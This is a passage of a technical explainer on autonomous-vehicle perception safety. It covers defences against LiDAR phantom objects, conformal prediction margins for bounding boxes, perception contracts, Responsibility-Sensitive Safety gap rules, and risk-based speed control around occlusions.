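CARLO reduced the phantoms' average success rate to 5.5 percent. Most of the phantoms that still got through had boxes that fit the injected points poorly, which made the share of empty space look normal. At least 99.5 percent of the boxes CARLO rejected were phantoms, and the real vehicles it rejected were all at least 40 metres away. Average precision rose slightly because the check also removed ordinary false alarms, such as a flower bed detected as a car.

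Sun and colleagues used the check only to separate real cars from phantoms, but the same principle applies to the boxes of real cars. The stopped car from the earlier example is 4.8 metres long, 1.9 metres wide and 20 metres ahead. For this car, the table gives a rough estimate of how much more empty space a wrong box would contain than the correct one, assuming that pulses passing the car hit something behind it.

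| Error in the box | Extra empty space |
|---|---|
| Turned crosswise | about 55% |
| 1 metre too close | about 20% |
| 1 metre too far away | none |
| 1 metre too short at the front | none |
| Heading reversed | none |

The check could catch a box turned sideways, and perhaps one placed too close, but not one facing backward. It also can't correct a length that the software has guessed for a car behind a van, because no pulse has crossed the hidden space. It misses the more dangerous error too, in which the car is closer than its box.

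### Replies to the free-space check

Sun and colleagues' second defence builds the same physics into the detector. In the sensor's view, a van and the car it hides are next to each other, even if they are metres apart on the road. The team had one network label the points in this view and passed its labels to an ordinary detector. The share of phantoms that fooled the detector fell to 2.3 percent, but PointPillars' average precision for moderately difficult cars also fell, from 76.9 to 74.1 percent.

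Later work found limits to both. *Shadow-Catcher* (2020) argues that the free-space check may not work for small objects such as pedestrians, because their boxes contain little space to examine. It instead examines the shadow behind an object, where pulses can't reach. *Security Analysis of Camera-LiDAR Fusion Against Black-Box Attacks on Autonomous Vehicles* (2021) reproduced all three methods. CARLO and the combined network worked only against phantoms close in front, and Shadow-Catcher had trouble when the shadows were noisy. CARLO also rejected more real vehicles as distance grew. More recently, *MirrorGuard* (2026) filters out false echoes from mirrors, removing them point by point before they can form a phantom.

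Shadows can also help reveal vehicles that the detector missed. A missed vehicle still blocks laser pulses, so a shadow with no box in front of it suggests that something is there. The survey *Navigating Threats* (2024) describes a defence based on this idea, but the defence needs some laser points from the missed object. *You Can't See Me* (2022) found that existing defences, most of them built to catch added objects, did not reliably reveal missing ones.

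### Margins from past errors

Even when no check raises an alarm, the software can attach an uncertainty estimate to each bounding box. The estimate should be calibrated, meaning that its probabilities match how often errors occur. If a detector assigns a 0.1 probability of being reversed to each of 100 predicted headings, about 10 of them should be reversed.

Conformal prediction calculates such margins from a detector's past errors. *Robust Vision-Based Runway Detection through Conformal Prediction and Conformal mAP* (2025) explains how to apply it to bounding boxes. Developers run the trained detector on a separate set of labelled scenes, match its boxes to the true ones, usually by overlap, and record the errors.

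Suppose engineers record how much too far away the detector placed the nearest surface of each of 99 vehicles. They sort the errors, and the 90th smallest is 0.6 metres. The software then treats every vehicle as 0.6 metres closer than detected. If the next vehicle comes from the same mix as the first 99, its error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, so the chance that it is no larger than 0.6 metres is at least 90 percent. This holds for any distribution of errors.

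All the numbers that define a box have to be right at once, so *Probabilistic Object Detection with Conformal Prediction* (2026) divides the permitted failure rate among them. For 90 percent coverage of a flat box with four coordinates, each coordinate may fail 2.5 percent of the time. With the seven numbers of a 3D box, each could fail only 1.4 percent of the time. That is a problem for heading, because some of the LiDAR detectors that Dumbre and colleagues tested predicted the opposite heading for more than 3 percent of cars. For those detectors, a margin that covers 98.6 percent of heading errors has to extend to nearly 180 degrees, which is too wide to show which way a car faces.

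### What the guarantee leaves out

The 90 percent is an average over all the calibration sets that the developers might have collected, but a car drives with only one. *Distribution-Free Probabilistic Environmental Control Barrier Functions with Application to Adaptive Cruise Control* (2026), which uses conformal bounds in a cruise controller, therefore raises the percentile by

√(ln(1/*β*) / (2*N*)),

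where *N* is the number of calibration examples and *β* is the accepted chance that the set is misleading. With 1,000 examples and *β* = 0.05, this adds 3.9 points, so the developers would take the 93.9th percentile instead of the 90th. With 100 examples it adds 12.2 points. The result is above 100, and no finite margin gives the guarantee.

The guarantee is also an average over vehicles. With 31 cars for every bus, as in nuScenes, a margin that held for 93 percent of cars and no buses would still hold for 90 percent of the two combined. *Probabilistic Object Detection with Conformal Prediction* addresses this by calibrating each class separately. By the formula above, a class needs about 150 examples for a 90 percent guarantee, and they should be different vehicles, because repeated sweeps of one parked bus aren't independent.

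Separate classes don't solve the problem of rare configurations, because a pickup towed backwards is in the same class as any other pickup, and a bus whose rear section hides its front is in the same class as ordinary buses. The calculation assumes that the next vehicle comes from the same mix as the calibration vehicles. If the calibration set contains no towed vehicles, the margin for one is based entirely on vehicles that behave differently, and the 90 percent guarantee doesn't apply to it. Some variants of conformal prediction allow for a shift in the data, but only if the shift is limited in size or of a known kind.

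A margin calibrated on matched boxes does not account for vehicles the detector missed, as *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026) notes in its review of these methods. To account for them, developers can also calibrate the confidence threshold, lowering it until the detector misses few enough objects, but this produces more phantom detections. They can also enlarge the boxes until they cover the missed objects, but this fails if an image has no boxes to enlarge.

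### Perception contracts

A margin is useful only if the rest of the system can stay safe within it. A perception contract defines, for each true state *x*, a set *M*(*x*) of outputs that the perception software may give. The software's output must always lie in this set (conformance), and the car must stay safe whichever output in the set its controller receives (correctness).

For example, a cruise controller might stay safe as long as the estimated gap to the car ahead is within 2 metres of the true gap. For a true gap of 20 metres, *M*(20) is then everything from 18 to 22 metres. Engineers can check such a contract in advance, but the car can't use it directly on the road, because it doesn't have the true gap. It can use the inverse,

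*M*<sup>−1</sup>(*y*) = {*x* : *y* ∈ *M*(*x*)},

which is the set of all true states that could have produced the output *y*. If the detector reports 20 metres, the true gap is somewhere between 18 and 22, and the cautious choice is to act as if it were 18.

*Learning Certifiably Robust Controllers Using Fragile Perception* (Sun, Musavi and colleagues, 2022) presented an early version of this idea. The software estimates a set of likely true states from each perceived state, then searches for a controller that is provably safe for that set. The search can fail if the perception software can't distinguish very different states, as could happen with a parked car whose front and back look the same.

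### Correcting a cruise controller

In *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026) tested the inverse of a contract in the CARLA simulator. The ego vehicle had to follow another car and stay in its lane. Its perception software estimated the gap to that car, the ego vehicle's distance from the lane centre and its angle to the lane. The researchers combined three road shapes, three controllers and six kinds of weather into 54 scenarios, and counted a run as unsafe if the ego vehicle hit the car ahead or left its lane.

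All 54 scenarios were safe with exact values from the simulator, but 45 were unsafe with learned perception. The correction made 33 of these 45 safe and kept the other 9 scenarios safe. In those 33 scenarios, the ego vehicle took 2.8 percent longer on average than with exact values, and at most 5.2 percent longer.

Miao and colleagues trained a Bayesian neural network to infer the true state from the perception output, using 5,000 pairs of the two collected in 20 kinds of simulated weather. The network's weights are probability distributions instead of fixed numbers, so running it repeatedly on one perception output gives a spread of possible true states. The software picks the state closest to a collision or to leaving the lane and passes it to the controller in place of the original estimate.

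The method provably keeps the car safe if the true state always lies in the set and if a car that is safe in the riskiest state is also safe in the others. In all 12 failures, the true state had fallen outside the set at some point. On test data, it was inside only 91.2 percent of the time, so about one estimate in eleven violated the contract's first condition. Miao and colleagues acknowledge that any method that learns the set from data has this weakness.

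Recovery also depended on the controller. Each of the three controllers had 15 unsafe scenarios. With the same perception software, the correction recovered 6 with the first controller, 12 with the second and all 15 with the third. Given the 91.2 percent figure, the true state probably left the set in some of the recovered scenarios too, without causing a crash.

The 45 unsafe scenarios don't show how often such software fails on the road. All of them were in fog or rain that the researchers had deliberately made severe, and the 9 clear-weather scenarios were all safe. The perception software was also modest, with a depth camera, a lane detector called LaneNet, and YOLOv8n, the smallest version of a detector that draws 2D boxes. A robotaxi with LiDAR and radar would have other ways to detect a car in fog.

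The test had no partly hidden vehicles, and the software didn't estimate the other car's heading or size. Extending the method to a half-hidden truck would require learning a set of possible lengths and headings. If that set included both a reversed and a correct heading, the riskiest choice would depend on whether the truck was about to move.

*VISION-SLS* (Leeman, Zhan et al., 2026) extends the idea with a controller that can also move to places where the camera gives better information. It kept a simulated car and a small wheeled robot within their safety limits using only camera images. Its guarantee likewise holds only as long as the measured error bounds do.

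### Rules for vehicles that no sensor can detect

All these methods start from some perception output, but a car behind a building may produce none. The planner then has to make assumptions about what might be there. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017), from the driver-assistance company Mobileye, proposed a set of such assumptions as part of Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a mathematical definition of careful driving.

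The basic rule of RSS is a minimum gap to the vehicle ahead:

*d*<sub>min</sub> = *v*<sub>r</sub>*ρ* + ½*a*<sub>acc</sub>*ρ*² + (*v*<sub>r</sub> + *ρ* *a*<sub>acc</sub>)²/(2*b*<sub>min</sub>) − *v*<sub>f</sub>²/(2*b*<sub>max</sub>).

Here *v*<sub>r</sub> and *v*<sub>f</sub> are the speeds of the rear and front vehicles, and *ρ* is the response time. The formula allows for a rear vehicle that accelerates at *a*<sub>acc</sub> during that time and then brakes at *b*<sub>min</sub> or harder, while the front vehicle brakes at up to *b*<sub>max</sub>. If both drive at 20 m/s, with *ρ* = 0.5 s, *a*<sub>acc</sub> = 2 m/s², *b*<sub>min</sub> = 6 m/s² and *b*<sub>max</sub> = 8 m/s², the minimum gap is 22 metres.

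The gap runs to the rearmost point of the vehicle ahead, whatever its shape, so the rule covers trailers and open doors if perception places them correctly. The rule also doesn't require predicting where that vehicle will go. In the Cruise collision, a minimum gap to the visible rear of the bus would not have depended on the predicted motion of its hidden front section.

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) lets the planner assume a speed limit for hidden vehicles, which can depend on the road and on who has priority. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues reject the most cautious assumption, that every hidden area contains a vehicle moving at the worst possible speed, because it would make ordinary driving impossible. At a junction where a building blocks the view, the ego vehicle could never go, because a fast enough car could always arrive just as it pulled out. With an assumed limit of 15 metres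 per second and a view of 30 metres of the crossing road, a hidden car is at least 2 seconds away. The ego vehicle can creep forward to see more of the road until it has enough time to cross or stop.

A similar assumption applies to sideways movement. When the ego vehicle passes a parked bus, it may assume that a car hidden behind it won't swerve out quickly, so it doesn't have to slow down much. In return, the ego vehicle must not pull out suddenly from behind an obstacle itself.

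On a highway, the car ahead may be hiding a stopped vehicle. At 30 metres per second, a car that brakes at 10 m/s² needs 45 metres to stop, and drivers often follow more closely than that. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) allows the shorter gap by assuming that the car ahead keeps a safe distance from whatever is in front of it. If that car swerves around a stopped vehicle at the last moment, the self-driving car behind it may crash even though it followed the RSS rules. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that no collisions occur if every road user follows these rules, so the guarantee is much weaker on roads where many people don't.

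### Slowing down in proportion to the risk

Another approach is to estimate how likely a hidden road user is and slow down accordingly. In *Safe Driving in Occluded Environments*, Wang, Jia and colleagues (2025) simulate many approaches to a junction at different positions and speeds, and record the share *Ψ* that end without a collision. The controller leaves the car's speed alone while *Ψ* is above a chosen level, 1 − *ε*. Below that level, it adjusts the speed so that

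d*Ψ*/d*t* ≥ −*η* (*Ψ* − (1 − *ε*)),

where *η* is a constant between 0 and 1. The right-hand side is positive when *Ψ* is too low, so the car has to become safer, and faster the further *Ψ* has fallen.

The controller was tested in CARLA with a parked truck that hid pedestrians, who stepped out at random times and walked at 1 metre per second. It was compared with three others: a worst-case controller that braked whenever the estimated risk was above zero, one that always stopped at the junction, and one that aimed for a constant speed. The table gives the share of 50 runs without a collision and the travel time for three starting distances and speeds.

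| Controller | 180 m, 2 m/s | 120 m, 6 m/s | 60 m, 2 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk-based | 98%, 26.9 s | 98%, 23.5 s | 100%, 11.2 s |
| Worst-case braking | 100%, 55.5 s | 98%, 31.4 s | 98%, 22.6 s |
| Always stops | 96%, 34.6 s | 96%, 28.8 s | 98%, 25.3 s |
| Constant speed | 100%, 32.7 s | 74%, 9.3 s | 90%, 14.9 s |

In the first setting, the risk-based controller took half as long as worst-case braking, and their safety differed by a single run. But the constant-speed controller also had no collisions there, so that setting was not a hard test. The second setting is more informative. A controller that ignored the hidden pedestrians took 9.3 seconds and collided in about a quarter of the runs. The risk-based controller took two and a half times as long, and worst-case braking took more than three times as long.

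The controller's risk estimates came from the same pattern of pedestrian arrivals as the test, an advantage that a real car would lack. Wang and colleagues say that the method extends to crossing vehicles if developers replace the models of motion and occlusion, but they did not test this. Vehicles would be harder to handle because a car at 10 metres per second covers in one second the distance these pedestrians covered in ten. The ego vehicle would have to slow down earlier or see further along the crossing road.

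### How cautious to be

Both approaches require a choice about how much risk to accept. In RSS, that choice is made by setting the assumed limits. If the front vehicle in the earlier example could stop instantly, the minimum gap would grow from 22 to 47 metres. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that driving this defensively would block traffic and confuse human drivers, and they want regulators to set the limits. Critics of worst-case braking, including Wang and colleagues, raise a similar objection about lost time, but prefer an explicit probability to a fixed assumption.

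An explicit probability is easier to debate, but the values tested so far are much too high for public roads. Wang and colleagues set *ε* to 5 or 10 percent per crossing, while Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues aim for one fatality in a billion hours of driving. Fifty runs are too few to show that a system meets the stricter target, since even 50 without a collision are compatible with a true collision rate of about 6 percent.

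With fixed limits, nobody has to estimate how often a car emerges from behind a particular truck. This matters most for rare events, because a risk estimate based on ordinary traffic would be close to zero and the car would hardly slow down. However, fixed limits also make the car slow down at all the corners where nothing is coming.
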